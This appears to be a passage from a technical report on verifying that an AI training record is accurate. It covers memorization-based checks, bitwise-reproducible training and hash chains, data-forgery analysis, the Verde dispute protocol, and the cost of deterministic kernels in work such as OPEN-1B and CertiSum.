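If the average loss on held-out text (text the trainer kept out of training) is 3.20 and the loss on d is 3.05, memorization of d is 0.15. Memorization should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trains on d and then slowly fade. If a checkpoint does not show this jump for the data that supposedly produced it, something is wrong with the record.

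Choi and colleagues found support for this when they trained GPT-2 on 8.8 billion tokens and saved 18 checkpoints. Average memorization of each segment's data was highest at the checkpoint right after that segment. The pattern disappeared when they compared the checkpoints with a false data order, but remained when they trained on the same data twice. They also tested published checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights, whose developers had released the exact data order. The pattern was clearer in larger models. A sample of 1% of the data was usually enough, and sometimes 0.1% was enough.

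One version of the test checks the order of the data. The verifier finds the median rise in memorization across examples from the whole run, then samples examples from one segment. If the model did not train on that segment just before the checkpoint, each example has a 50% chance of being above the median. If 65 out of 100 are above it, the record is probably right, because a count that high would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time.

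Another version estimates how much of the claimed data the trainer skipped. The verifier finds the level that 10% of held-out examples fall below. Skipped examples behave like held-out ones, so about 10% of them should also fall below that level, while examples the model trained on rarely do. If 0.5% of a segment's examples fall below it, the trainer skipped at most about 5% of the segment, and if 6% do, at most about 60%. This is only an upper limit, so the verifier uses it to decide which segments to replay. On GPT-2, this method distinguished complete segments from ones missing even a small share of their data, but on the smallest Pythia model the limit was too loose to help.

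The stated overhead, before any replay, is 1.3% of the computation used for training. For each segment, the verifier measures the loss on four samples, each as large as 1% of the segment. Two measurements use the segment's own examples, before and after training on them. One uses held-out text, and one uses examples from across the run. Measuring the loss takes about a third as much computation as training on the same text, so the total is 4 × 1% × ⅓, or 1.3%. A verifier who also replays 5% of the segments would use 6.3% in total.

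Related tests can show that one model derives from another, but they don't check whether a training record is complete. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the order of a developer's training data to test whether someone trained another model independently of the developer's. A developer who wants to keep most of the data secret could disclose only part of the order, such as the sequence of Wikipedia articles. The paper's tests require either a lot of text from the other model or retraining several models.

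A major weakness of memorization tests is that the verifier can only test examples that the trainer has disclosed. Those examples can show the normal pattern even if the trainer also used other data. Choi and colleagues therefore also replay segments in which the weights moved unusually far. They replay some random segments too, since no single segment would stand out if the trainer had added data to all of them. A modest amount of extra data in a few segments could still go undetected. Su and colleagues also found that a memorization test missed deliberate changes meant to alter a few of a model's answers.

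The signal also weakens towards the end of training, as the learning rate falls. For the smallest Pythia model, examples from the last segments were barely distinguishable from held-out text, although the signal stayed clear in the billion-weight model. The full protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning, because the trainer can't commit in advance to data the model hasn't generated yet.

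## What does an exact match add?

When training is bitwise reproducible, the verifier doesn't need a tolerance. An honest replay produces the same bits as the recorded run, so the verifier can compare two hashes without first measuring how much honest runs differ. If every step matches exactly, the verifier can also conclude that the whole run matches, which doesn't follow when the steps match only approximately.

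### From single steps to the final weights

Let Sₜ again be the complete state of a run after t steps, bₜ the recorded batch for the next step, and F everything that the recorded code does in one step. If the arithmetic is bitwise reproducible, F is a fixed function: the same state and batch give the same new state on every machine in the stated set. An honest run therefore satisfies

Sₜ₊₁ = F(Sₜ, bₜ)

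Suppose the training record contains a hash hₜ of every state, and verifiers have between them confirmed that

- the starting state generated from the recorded seed has the hash h₀;
- for every t, applying F to the state with hash hₜ and the batch bₜ gives a state with hash hₜ₊₁.

If the state behind hₜ is the one a full rerun would reach after t steps, then the state behind hₜ₊₁ is the one it would reach after t+1 steps, because F is deterministic. By induction, the final weights are exactly what the recorded seed, code and data produce, and any other weights would have failed the check.

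A tolerance leaves a trainer much more room to alter the weights than an exact match does. Suppose a run has 800 segments, and each passes if its final weights differ from the replay's by at most 5% of the distance the weights moved in that segment. A trainer could push the weights by that 5% in the same direction in every segment, and every segment would still pass. If training neither damped nor magnified the pushes, they would add up to the movement of 40 whole segments.

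Exact reproducibility also reduces the storage needed for verification. A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so hashes for all 80,957 steps of OPEN-1B would take 2.6 MB, compared with about 1.3 PB for the states. The verifier can regenerate any missing state from an earlier one. Donaghy and colleagues released checkpoints every 100 steps, with a tool that lets anyone re-run and verify any step. To check step 12,346, you load checkpoint 12,300 and run 45 steps to recover the trainer's exact state, then run step 12,346 and compare the result with the trainer's.

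### What the argument assumes

The hash function has to be collision-resistant, meaning that nobody can find two different files with the same hash. MD5 fails this requirement, while finding a collision in SHA-256 by trial and error would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts.

The hash also has to cover everything that affects the next training step, including the optimizer's state and the state of the random number generator. Suppose it covers the weights but not Adam's running averages m and v, which the trainer supplies separately for each check. A weight is 0.01, its gradient is 0.001 and the learning rate is 0.001, but the trainer wants the weight to become 0.02. If the trainer supplies m = −0.00046 and v = 0, the update rule (at the usual settings β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999) raises the weight by about 0.01 in one step. The trainer can choose averages for every other weight in the same way, so the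 replay matches almost any weights it wants.

Finally, someone has to check the code, because F is whatever the recorded code does, including its mistakes. If the program silently drops every tenth document, each replay drops the same documents and the hashes still match.

### Checking only some of the steps

The induction holds only if verifiers check every step. Even if they check 99% of the steps, a single unchecked step could replace the weights with those of a different model. All later steps would still match, because each replay starts from the recorded state.

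Random sampling therefore catches a false record only with some probability, as it does for checks with a tolerance. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu (2026) proposes a scheme of this kind for language models and tests it on training runs for models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. The scheme combines fast fingerprints of a model's behaviour with occasional replay challenges, and rejects bad runs with a probability that the verifier can raise.

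Exact matching limits a dishonest trainer more than a tolerance does, even when the verifier replays only some of the training steps. Under a tolerance, the trainer's safest approach is to spread a change over many steps, so that each step stays within the tolerance and passes. With exact matching, any altered step fails on replay, however small the change, so the trainer does better to alter as few steps as possible and make each change large. A verifier can look for large changes by measuring the distance between neighbouring checkpoints, without replaying anything.

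### Could other data have given the same weights?

A matching replay shows that the recorded batch leads to the recorded weights. But a different batch might lead to the same weights, in which case a trainer could train on forbidden documents, record others and still pass. Researchers call this forging. *zkUnlearner* (2025) calls it "exact forgery" when the substitute batch gives the identical update, and "approximate forgery" when the update differs slightly.

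Much of this research concerns machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of a training example from a finished model. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) argues that forged batches exist, based on how averages behave. The gradient of a batch is an average over its examples, and averages of many random draws cluster around a common mean. By Markov's inequality, the chance that a batch of b examples has a gradient at least ε away from the mean is at most

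σ² / (b·ε²)

where σ² is the average squared distance of a single example's gradient from the mean. With σ = 1 and b = 64, at least 93.75% of batches are within 0.5 of the mean, so two batches with no examples in common are usually within 1 of each other. But for any ε below 0.125, the bound exceeds 100% and tells us nothing. The argument supports approximate forgery and leaves exact forgery open.

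Baluta's doctoral thesis, *Rigorous Security Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (2023), gives a test that can prove that exact forgery is impossible at a particular checkpoint. Baluta and four co-authors also published the result as a conference paper, *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*.

The test starts from the gradient gᵢ of each example in the dataset. Under plain gradient descent, two batches of the same size give the same update if their gradients have the same sum. Subtracting one sum from the other gives

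z₁·g₁ + z₂·g₂ + … + zₘ·gₘ = 0

where zᵢ is 1 if example i is only in the original batch, −1 if it is only in the forged one, and 0 if it is in both or neither. Forging is possible only if this equation has a solution in which some zᵢ isn't 0.

Searching through all the combinations of examples would take far too long, so Baluta checks only whether numbers are odd or even. This requires the gradients to be fixed-point numbers, which are whole multiples of one small unit. In an exact forgery, adding some examples' gradients and subtracting others must give zero for every weight. Zero is even, and subtracting a number instead of adding it doesn't change whether the total is odd or even, so the chosen examples' gradients must add up to an even number of units for every weight.

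Baluta's example has three weights and three training examples. In units of a quarter, the gradients are (4, 8, 15), (−8, 5, 8) and (1, 8, 4). Only the first gradient has an odd number in the third position, so any combination that includes it has an odd total there, which can't be zero. The same reasoning applies to the second gradient in the second position and the third gradient in the first position, so no exact forgery exists.

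For thousands of examples, a computer puts the last bits in a table with a row for each weight and a column for each example. It then uses Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving systems of linear equations, to check whether any selection of columns has an even total in every row. If none does, forging is impossible at that step. Otherwise the test is inconclusive, because the full gradients might still not cancel.

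Baluta tested three small image networks, using 25,600 training images at each checkpoint:

| Network | Weights | Checkpoints tested | Average time per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet5 | 61,706 | 25 | 23 seconds |
| ResNet-mini | 1,487,370 | 25 | 22 minutes |
| VGG-mini | 5,742,986 | 5 | 2.7 hours |

All 55 checkpoints were unforgeable, as expected if the last bits are close to random. If those bits were independent coin flips, the chance that LeNet5 failed the test at a given checkpoint would be less than 1 in 2³⁶¹⁰⁶, because the table has 36,106 more rows than columns.

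The proof depends on several conditions:

- The model must have more weights than the dataset has examples. Baluta notes that a language model with 220 million weights, trained on about 365 million documents, would not qualify.
- The forged batch must have the same size as the original and come from the dataset that the trainer disclosed.
- The gradients must be in fixed-point form. Baluta trained the networks in 64-bit floating point and converted the gradients to 26 fractional bits afterwards, so the proofs apply to the converted gradients.
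- The training record must include every step.

The third condition is a serious limitation, since almost all training uses floating point. When Baluta added the same 1,024 gradients in 1,000 random orders, all 1,000 totals were different, so "the same update" isn't well defined unless the order is fixed. Bitwise reproducible training fixes the order, but the odd-and-even argument still doesn't apply, because rounding can turn an odd last digit into an even one.

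### Why did earlier work reach the opposite answer?

Earlier researchers had tested the same networks and concluded that their checkpoints were forgeable, counting an update as forged if it was close enough to the original. Baluta repeated their procedure, which draws 400 random batches, takes one training step with each and keeps the result nearest to the recorded weights. Even the closest forgery in any of the experiments left at least one weight off by 1.56 × 10⁻⁴. Doubling the number of candidates to 800 barely helped.

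By comparison, adding the same gradients in a different order changed the totals by at most about 10⁻¹², so the best forgery's error was more than 100 million times larger than the rounding error. A verifier could easily separate the two with a suitable tolerance. But that gap depends on the 64-bit arithmetic. Language models use shorter formats with far larger rounding errors, so a tolerance that accepts honest replays of their training leaves more room for forged batches.

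Baluta also continued training on the original data after the forged step. The forged LeNet5 and ResNet-mini weights moved further from the recorded ones over the next 3,000 steps. The VGG-mini difference shrank at first and took about 8,000 steps to exceed its original size.

Rounding differences grew much faster in relative terms. Baluta started pairs of runs whose weights differed by 2 to 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ because they added numbers in different orders, then trained both on identical batches. After one pass through the data, the largest difference in any weight was between 0.0003 and 0.002, at least six billion times the starting difference. After five passes it was between 0.003 and 0.006. Baluta concludes that approximate equality at one step is a poor basis for a security definition, since the finished models are clearly distinguishable. This is a good objection if the verifier replays the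 rest of the run from the forged step, but a weaker one if every replay starts from the next recorded checkpoint, because that keeps the difference from growing.

A trainer who wants to deny using a particular document needs a forged substitute for every batch that contained it. The verifier can therefore refute the denial by finding one of those batches that can't be forged.

A trainer who can invent data has more options. Suliman, Kadhe and colleagues (2024), in *Data Forging Is Harder than You Think*, tried to construct forged batches by simple optimization and got large errors. Their analysis suggests that forged batches are hard to find efficiently even for logistic regression, a very simple classifier. But *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) later proved that exact forgery is possible for single-layer networks if the batch can contain anything, and constructed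 examples for two image datasets.

Different training data can produce the same gradient. In a single-layer network with one example per batch, the gradient is the input multiplied by the prediction error, so doubling the input and halving the error leaves it unchanged. A forger can get any error it needs by choosing a suitable label, but that label might be a fraction, such as 0.37 for "cat", which an inspector would probably question. Whether someone could do the same for a deep network with plausible documents is an open problem. Until it is settled, a verifier should require the trainer to commit to a dataset before anyone selects the steps to check.

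### Settling a dispute between two trainers

Exact matches also make it possible to settle disagreements with very little computation. In *Verde* (2025), Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues consider a client who pays two or more trainers to run the same training job. If the trainers return different weights, a referee with only a small computer has to decide who is right.

Their procedure adapts an older method for ordinary computer programs. Suppose a run has 100,000 steps. The trainers agree on the starting state but not on the final one, so at some step they must go from the same state to different ones. The referee can find that step by binary search. It asks both trainers for their hash after step 50,000. If the hashes match, it searches the second half, and if they differ, it searches the first. Each round halves the interval, and since 2¹⁷ is 131,072, the referee needs at most 17 rounds.

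This works best if the trainers have a hash for every step, which is expensive for large models. Arun and colleagues report that hashing the weights and optimizer state of a model with 8 billion weights takes around 15 seconds, so 100,000 hashes would take more than 17 days on one processor. *Verde* therefore replaces binary search with a search over fewer checkpoints. With 20 per round, it goes as follows:

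1. The trainers save a checkpoint every 5,000 steps during training. The referee compares the 20 hashes and picks the first interval that ends in a disagreement.
2. Both trainers rerun those 5,000 steps, taking a hash every 250 steps.
3. They rerun the disputed 250 steps, taking a hash every 13 steps or so.
4. They rerun the last 13 steps and take a hash after each one.

Four rounds are enough, and each trainer repeats about 5,260 steps, or 5.3% of the run. With 100 checkpoints per round, the repeated work falls to about 1%, but the saved weights of the 8-billion-weight model take up a few terabytes instead of a few hundred gigabytes.

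Replaying the disputed step would require enough memory for the whole model, so the referee narrows the dispute to a single operation, such as one matrix multiplication. Each trainer lists the step's operations in a fixed order, with hashes of each operation's inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first entry where the lists differ.

The checkpoint hash is the root of a Merkle tree over this list, which stops a trainer from changing its claims between the two searches. A Merkle tree hashes the entries, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash remains. Changing any entry changes the root. A trainer can prove that an entry belongs to the tree by revealing only one hash per level, or about 20 for a million entries.

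The referee's next step depends on how the two entries differ. If the trainers list different operations, the referee checks the client's description of the model. If they list different inputs, it traces the input to the agreed starting state or to an earlier operation whose output both trainers accepted. The referee needs to compute something only if the trainers agree on the inputs but disagree on the output. It then performs that one operation, which according to Arun and colleagues takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

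### What does the procedure cost, and whom does it trust?

If at least one trainer is honest, the referee accepts that trainer's result, however many others are dishonest. The method therefore needs only one honest trainer, rather than an honest majority. But if all the trainers are dishonest and disagree, the referee accepts one of the false results. If they all return the same false result, there is no dispute, so nobody checks it. Arun and colleagues therefore want trainers who are unlikely to collude or to share the same faults, as trainers using the same data centre might.

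The main drawback is that at least two parties have to do the training, and each has to use bitwise reproducible operations. Arun and colleagues built a library of these operations called RepOps. Training a language model with about a billion weights took 67% longer with RepOps than with ordinary software on an NVIDIA A100, and 374% longer on the older T4. Two trainers with A100s would therefore use about 3.3 times the computation of one ordinary run, and two with T4s about 9.5 times. The researchers estimate that a cryptographic proof would take 10,000 times the original computation or more. Their RepOps measurements cover only fp32 arithmetic on a single GPU, so they don't show how much longer a large modern run would take.

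No frontier developer will pay a competitor to repeat an entire run, but the second party can be an inspector who replays only one segment. Gensyn's summary of its *Verde* research describes a verifier who checks a supplier's work and uses the procedure to convince a neutral referee of an error. In the same way, an inspector whose replay produced a different hash could prove the discrepancy to a court or a treaty body that has only an ordinary computer.

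### Why the search fails if honest machines differ

The search works only if a disagreement means that somebody made an error. Suppose that two trainers use ordinary software on different GPUs, and that one of them secretly changes the data at step 61,234. Their hashes probably differ after the first step because of rounding, so the referee examines that step and never reaches step 61,234. It finds a matrix multiplication with two slightly different results and recomputes it. If its result happens to match the dishonest trainer's, it rejects the honest one. If its result matches neither, it has no basis for a decision.

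If the referee ignores small differences and continues the search, comparing hashes can't locate the next disagreement, because every hash after the first rounding difference differs too. Comparing the weights themselves isn't reliable either, because the distance between the two runs grows gradually and a small change to the data may not stand out from that growth.

### What does a mismatch show?

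If honest replays always match, a mismatch means something is wrong with the record or the replay. A second replay on another machine can usually show which. A wrong record doesn't prove that anyone lied. An engineer may have updated a library during the run without logging it, or a chip may have silently returned a wrong number.

Exact arithmetic makes many explanations for a mismatch testable. If the trainer blames a software update, the verifier can replay the steps before it with the old version and the steps after it with the new one, and both should match bit for bit. If the trainer admits that some documents are missing from the record, adding them should restore the match. An explanation that is nearly right still gives the wrong hash, so a trainer can't easily make up a false one that passes after the fact.

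Hardware faults are the exception, because a healthy machine won't repeat them. The pattern of mismatches gives some evidence of a fault. A brief fault affects one step or a few, and later steps match again because the rerun starts them from the recorded state, which already contains the error. The first operation that differs may also be a matrix multiplication with a few absurd values. But a dishonest trainer could change the weights once, producing the same pattern, and blame a chip.

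These faults are common enough to matter for large runs. Lei and colleagues found one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours at ByteDance. At that rate, OPEN-1B's run of about 32,000 GPU-hours had less than a 2% chance of an incident. A run on 10,000 GPUs for 90 days would have about 11. If each incident affected a different one of 800 segments, a verifier who replayed 100 random segments would find at least one mismatch about 77% of the time. A rule that rejects any run with a mismatch would therefore reject most honest runs of that size.

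The trainer can avoid much of this problem by repeating steps on other machines during the run and returning to the last good checkpoint when the results differ, so that the faulty step never enters the final record. If a fault gets through, the verifier can treat it as an isolated mismatch, because the steps before and after it still match exactly. The difference between the replayed and recorded states gives the size of the change. Even a small change could be harmful, since the trainer could have chosen its direction. *Verde*'s procedure recognizes only correct and incorrect results, so an honest trainer with a faulty chip loses the dispute.

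## How is training made to give the same bits, and at what cost?

Engineers can make a sum reproducible by always adding the numbers in the same order, or by making every addition exact so the order doesn't matter. Fixing the order slows training only slightly if all the machines are of the same type. The slowdown is much larger across different chips, because an order that is fast on one chip is often slow on another.

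### Settings for one type of machine

PyTorch has a deterministic mode. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, it replaces nondeterministic operations with deterministic ones and raises an error if there is no replacement. Training a large language model takes further settings, because the work also passes through other libraries. The vLLM project's documentation for vime, a reinforcement-learning tool, lists the changes that users must make before training with NVIDIA's Megatron software:

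- switch on Megatron's own deterministic mode;
- uninstall FlashAttention-3, the attention kernel that sometimes uses atomic additions for gradients;
- make NCCL, the communication library, always use its ring algorithm;
- forbid nondeterministic algorithms in NVIDIA's Transformer Engine library;
- give the matrix library cuBLAS a fixed amount of scratch memory.

Setting the random seeds does not by itself make training give the same bits. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide to the company's Primus training software, lists seeded runs and bitwise-deterministic runs as separate goals and describes only seeded runs as low-overhead.

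Published figures for the slowdown vary widely. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* cites 20 to 30% for PyTorch's global setting. The networks in that study needed a deterministic version of only one operation, a type of averaging, and a handwritten version slowed training by about 1%. Intel warns that its mathematics library for CPUs can lose more than half its speed when users fix which processor instructions it uses. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an overhead of 2% for deterministic training with NVIDIA's Megatron Core. The slowdown seems to depend mainly on how many operations need replacing and how much work has gone into the replacements.

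### Where the extra time goes

The three settings for reductions in NVIDIA's CCCL library show what each level of reproducibility requires. With no guarantee, the GPU adds everything in a single kernel, using atomic additions. The default setting gives the same result on every run on the same GPU. Each lane adds its own numbers, small groups of lanes combine their totals, larger blocks combine those, and a second kernel adds the block totals. The extra kernel launch and memory traffic matter most for short lists.

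The strictest setting gives the same result on different GPUs. It sorts the inputs into bins by exponent. Numbers in one bin are, roughly speaking, whole multiples of the same small unit, so they add up exactly in any order, and the program rounds only when it combines the bins. In the earlier bf16 example, 256, 1, 1 and 1 added up to 256, 258 or 260 depending on the order. If 256 goes in one bin and the ones in another, the ones always add up to 3, and the total always rounds to 260. This setting reportedly takes 20 to 30% longer for large inputs, but that figure comes from an AI-generated summary on NVIDIA's page and is only a rough guide.

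Attention is harder to make deterministic. In the backward pass, the gradient for each query (the vector a token uses to look for relevant earlier tokens) is a sum over many blocks of text, which different parts of the GPU process. *DASH* (2026) describes two existing solutions. Some kernels calculate the query gradients in a separate pass, which requires reading some data from memory twice. FlashAttention-2 stores the contributions from all blocks and adds them up in another kernel, which takes more memory. *DASH* instead schedules the blocks so that the contributions arrive in a fixed order while the GPU stays busy.

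### DeepSeek's deterministic kernels

The Chinese developer DeepSeek solved these problems for a large modern model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes kernels that are deterministic and also batch-invariant, meaning a token's results don't depend on its position in the batch. DeepSeek replaced cuBLAS throughout with its own matrix library and mostly stopped splitting long sums between groups of lanes.

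The remaining nondeterminism was mainly in the backward pass, where DeepSeek made three changes:

- For attention, each processing unit on the GPU now adds up its gradients in a separate buffer, and a final step combines the buffers in a fixed order. Previously the units used atomic additions on shared memory.
- In the mixture-of-experts layers, several GPUs used to write to the same buffer on another GPU, and their timing decided where each token went. DeepSeek now fixes the token order beforehand and gives each sender its own buffer.
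- One component has a matrix multiplication with only 24 outputs, too few to keep a GPU busy unless the sums are split. DeepSeek still splits them, but saves the pieces and adds them in a fixed order in a later kernel.

DeepSeek calls the overhead "minimal" but gives no overall figure. It says its matrix kernels match or beat the usual split versions in most major cases. These are the developer's own claims, but a low overhead is plausible given the 2% for Megatron Core.

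DeepSeek says deterministic training makes it easier to find hardware faults, software bugs and the causes of sudden jumps in the loss. It does not cite outside verification as a reason. In *OpGuard*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, working with ByteDance, also use bitwise comparison to debug language-model training. They argue that comparing losses between runs is too noisy to show where an error began. Large developers therefore have their own reasons to accept the overhead of determinism, and a verifier could benefit from it.

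A verifier would still need the same type of hardware, since tensor cores differ between GPU generations. It would also need the same random numbers, because DeepSeek uses stochastic rounding for some gradients before GPUs exchange them. Stochastic rounding rounds up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely.

### Making different chips agree

*RepDL* (Xie, Zhang and Chen, 2025) presents an open-source library from Microsoft for getting the same bits on different platforms. It combines correct rounding with sums whose results don't depend on the order a machine would normally use. Correct rounding means that an operation returns the representable number closest to the exact answer, with a fixed rule for ties. Two chips that both round correctly must therefore agree, even if they calculate functions such as exponentials in completely different ways. Rhyner and colleagues list RepDL's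 overhead as not reported.

Arun and colleagues built on this approach in RepOps, their library for settling disputes between trainers. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices produces about 16.8 million separate sums, each with 4,096 terms. RepOps calculates many sums at once but adds the terms within each sum one after another. Because so many sums can be calculated in parallel, adding the terms this way slows the multiplication less than one might expect.

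For large matrices, the reproducible multiplication took about 35% longer than the ordinary one on an NVIDIA T4 and 60 to 70% longer on an RTX 3090. These measurements don't fit the overhead of under 30% that Arun and colleagues state in their introduction. For 256 × 256 matrices, the reproducible multiplication took about 200% longer. Training DistilBERT, which has only 66 million weights, took 312% longer on an A100, compared with 67% for the billion-weight model. This was partly because Arun and colleagues had not optimized some of the operations that DistilBERT uses.

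This version of RepOps worked only in fp32 and on one GPU per run. It also relied on chips rounding each basic operation the same way, but Rhyner and colleagues point out that low-precision matrix hardware does not do this. Large training runs use low precision and many GPUs, so the method had to change before it could train a useful language model.

### OPEN-1B

Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn adapted RepOps to train OPEN-1B in 2026. They trained the 1.61-billion-weight model on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps, using 48 NVIDIA H100 GPUs, eight in each of six servers.

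To get the same bits on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple GPUs and ordinary processors, they dealt with the causes of differences as follows:

- **Sums.** Every sum uses one order on all hardware, even where a chip would be faster with another.
- **Multiply-add.** RepOps always rounds after the multiplication and again after the addition, so the compiler never gets to choose a fused instruction.
- **Subnormals.** Apple's GPUs turn these tiny numbers into zero, so RepOps makes NVIDIA GPUs and ordinary processors do the same. All the machines have to match the least capable one.
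- **Averages.** The program never divides. It multiplies by a reciprocal calculated in advance, because chips disagree about division.
- **Random numbers.** An ordinary generator updates a hidden state after each draw, so the results depend on who draws first. RepOps instead uses a counter-based generator, which calculates the number at position i directly from the seed and i. A thousand lanes can fill in a thousand positions in any order and still get the same list.

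The main layers use 8-bit integers (int8) for their matrix multiplications. Integers were chosen for speed, but they also make the results easier to reproduce because adding them needs no rounding. The product of two 8-bit integers is at most 16,384 in magnitude, so a 32-bit total can hold over 131,000 of these products without overflowing. The tensor cores can therefore add them in any order and get the same total. The query gradients in attention accumulate in 64-bit fixed-point numbers, which also add without rounding.

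The data order depends only on the seed and the list of files. One random generator picks the source of the next document, such as web pages or code. Others shuffle each source's files and the documents within them. The program joins the chosen documents together and cuts the text into numbered windows of 4,097 tokens before dividing the work between GPUs. Window m goes to the worker whose number is the remainder when m is divided by the number of workers. Window 60 has the same contents however many workers there are, but it goes to worker 12 if there are 48 and to worker 4 if there are eight.

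### How one device repeats the work of 48

For most of the run, each training step used 1,152 windows. Each of the 48 GPUs processed 24 of them, in six groups of four. When the replay program adds up the gradients on one device, it has to follow the cluster's order, because a different order would give slightly different bits.

It starts from the state before the step and reconstructs the 1,152 windows. Then it does the following:

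1. It takes the role of the first GPU and processes that GPU's six groups in turn, multiplying each gradient by 1/6 and adding it to a running total.
2. It does the same for the other seven GPUs in the first server. It adds the eight totals in order of GPU number and multiplies the result by 1/8.
3. It repeats this for the other five servers. If the six server averages are n₀ to n₅, it combines them as ((n₀ + n₁) + (n₂ + n₃)) + (n₄ + n₅), then multiplies by 1/6.
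4. It applies the optimizer to the final gradient, hashes the new state and compares the hash with the published one.

The cluster had to group its additions in this same way during training, so Donaghy and colleagues replaced NCCL's sums. Within a server, each GPU collects the gradients for an eighth of the weights from the other GPUs and adds them in order of GPU number. The servers then add their totals in pairs, as in the formula above.

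The device keeps a running total for the current server, merges finished pairs as soon as it can, and moves totals it isn't using to disk, so it doesn't need to hold 48 gradients at once.

The brackets come from the original arrangement of six servers with eight GPUs each. A run on 24 GPUs would read the same data but group the gradients differently, so it could end with different bits unless it imitated that arrangement. The arrangement is therefore part of the training record.

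Donaghy and colleagues could partly test this during training because the run stopped several times for engineering reasons. After each restart, they compared the hashes of repeated steps with the earlier ones, which is good evidence that the cluster could reproduce its own work. However, Rhyner and colleagues note that Donaghy and colleagues report no replay on a different number of devices, which a single-device audit requires. The design should make such a replay possible, and others can try it with the released software.

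### What did OPEN-1B cost?

Donaghy and colleagues compared their software with ordinary PyTorch on the same model, data and GPUs. Their speeds correspond to the following times for a step of 4.7 million tokens:

| Software | One server (8 GPUs) | Six servers (48 GPUs) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PyTorch, bf16 | 16 s | 4.2 s |
| RepOps, bf16 | 200 s | 37 s |
| RepOps, int8 | 112 s | 22 s |
| RepOps, int8, hashing every step | 118 s | 28 s |

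On one server, ordinary PyTorch was 12.2 times as fast as reproducible bf16 and 6.8 times as fast as reproducible int8. On six servers, it was only 5.2 times as fast as reproducible int8, because the servers had a slow network and waiting for it took up a larger share of PyTorch's much shorter steps.

Hashing took about 6 seconds per step, or 21% of the time on six servers. With hashing included, the run was about 6.7 times slower than ordinary PyTorch would have been. Donaghy and colleagues attribute the hashing time to auditing rather than reproducibility, since the bits would be the same without it. Hashing was slow because the program first copied the state from the GPUs to the servers' main processors, and they expect hashing on the GPUs to remove nearly all of this time. A trainer could also hash only every hundredth step, but a mismatch would then narrow the error down to 100 steps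 instead of a single step.

### How much of this is the price of reproducibility?

The 12.2-fold gap is the fairer comparison because both sides use bf16. The 6.8-fold gap compares reproducible int8 with ordinary bf16, so it understates the slowdown from reproducibility, since ordinary software would probably also run faster with int8.

Using int8 also reduces model quality. By the end of training, OPEN-1B's loss was about 0.2 higher than that of the bf16 PyTorch version, or about 22% higher perplexity. An early int8 attention kernel also returned gradients of exactly zero for the queries, until Donaghy and colleagues added a scale factor. Both problems come from low precision, so they could also occur in int8 training that isn't reproducible.

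Reproducibility also lowers quality indirectly, because slower training gets through fewer tokens with the same computing budget. OPEN-1B averaged 50.1 on ten standard tests, while OLMo 2 1B, a similar-sized model trained on ten times as many tokens, averaged 61.5. Donaghy and colleagues attribute OPEN-1B's shorter training partly to the overhead of reproducibility.

Much of the remaining gap probably comes from immature software and could be reduced with better engineering. On one server, the reproducible int8 version used only 5.9% of the GPUs' theoretical bf16 speed, compared with 40.5% for PyTorch. H100s can multiply int8 numbers about twice as fast as bf16 numbers, so most of their capacity was idle. Exchanging gradients between servers also took 3.5 times as long as with NCCL, because the deterministic version sends the whole gradient at every stage instead of a fraction of it.

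Some of the bf16 slowdown is harder to avoid. Tensor cores from different GPU generations add bf16 products differently, so a program that must give the same bits on all of them, and on ordinary processors, can't simply use each chip's fastest instructions.

### Exact sums in four bits

Rhyner and colleagues provide the best evidence that training can be reproduced across hardware with much less overhead. Their system, CertiSum, trains with MXFP4, a format that stores each number in four bits and gives every block of 32 numbers a shared scale. Before scaling, the only possible absolute values are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6.

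Every product of two such numbers is a whole multiple of 0.25. The largest is 6 × 6 = 36, or 144 units of 0.25. An fp32 number can exactly hold any whole number of units up to 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million. If all the blocks have the same scale, a sum of 4,096 products is at most about 590,000 units, so no addition needs rounding. AMD and NVIDIA chips can then add the products in different orders and still get the same bits.

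Real blocks have different scales, which can make the totals too large to add without rounding, so CertiSum checks whether rounding could have occurred. While converting the inputs to four bits, it records a few statistics for each row, such as the sum of the absolute values and the largest value. Multiplying one row's sum by the other row's largest value gives an upper limit on every partial total. If this limit is below 2²⁴ units, CertiSum keeps the fast result. Otherwise it computes tighter limits, and if those fail too, it recalculates the sum exactly. On a collection of educational web pages, 99.2% of the outputs needed no more than 24 bits.

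In the main test, Rhyner and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight Qwen model for 200 steps on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, using one GPU and then four. The losses matched exactly at every step, as did the hashes of the final weights and optimizer states. With the vendors' own software, the losses differed from the first step onward, by up to 13% on web text and up to 20% on code. In another test, on AMD GPUs, they changed the number of GPUs and the division of work every 40 steps. The results still matched those of a single GPU, so a verifier would not have to group additions the same way the original cluster did.

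Training steps with CertiSum took 11.8 to 60.5% longer than with a similar but inexact four-bit version, and up to 77.3% longer for smaller inputs. With larger inputs, CertiSum was at least as fast as ordinary bf16 training. Steps also took 16 to 22% longer on code than on web text.

These percentages aren't directly comparable with OPEN-1B's. The researchers measured the overhead against their own inexact version, and it might look larger against a better-optimized one. The tests used at most four GPUs and 200 steps, and covered only recent data-centre chips with built-in support for the format. OPEN-1B ran for 80,957 steps and also supports laptops. Still, the results suggest that getting the same bits on different chips doesn't have to slow training by five to twelve times.

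### Can a crowd check the whole run?

Whether volunteers can check OPEN-1B step by step depends on how long each step takes to replay. Donaghy and colleagues don't report the replay time on a single device, but their speed measurements allow an estimate. Eight H100s processed 42,100 tokens per second, so one would process about 5,300. It would replay a step of 4.7 million tokens in about 15 minutes, and the larger steps near the end of training in about 30. A device a tenth as fast would need about two and a half hours for a 4.7-million-token step.

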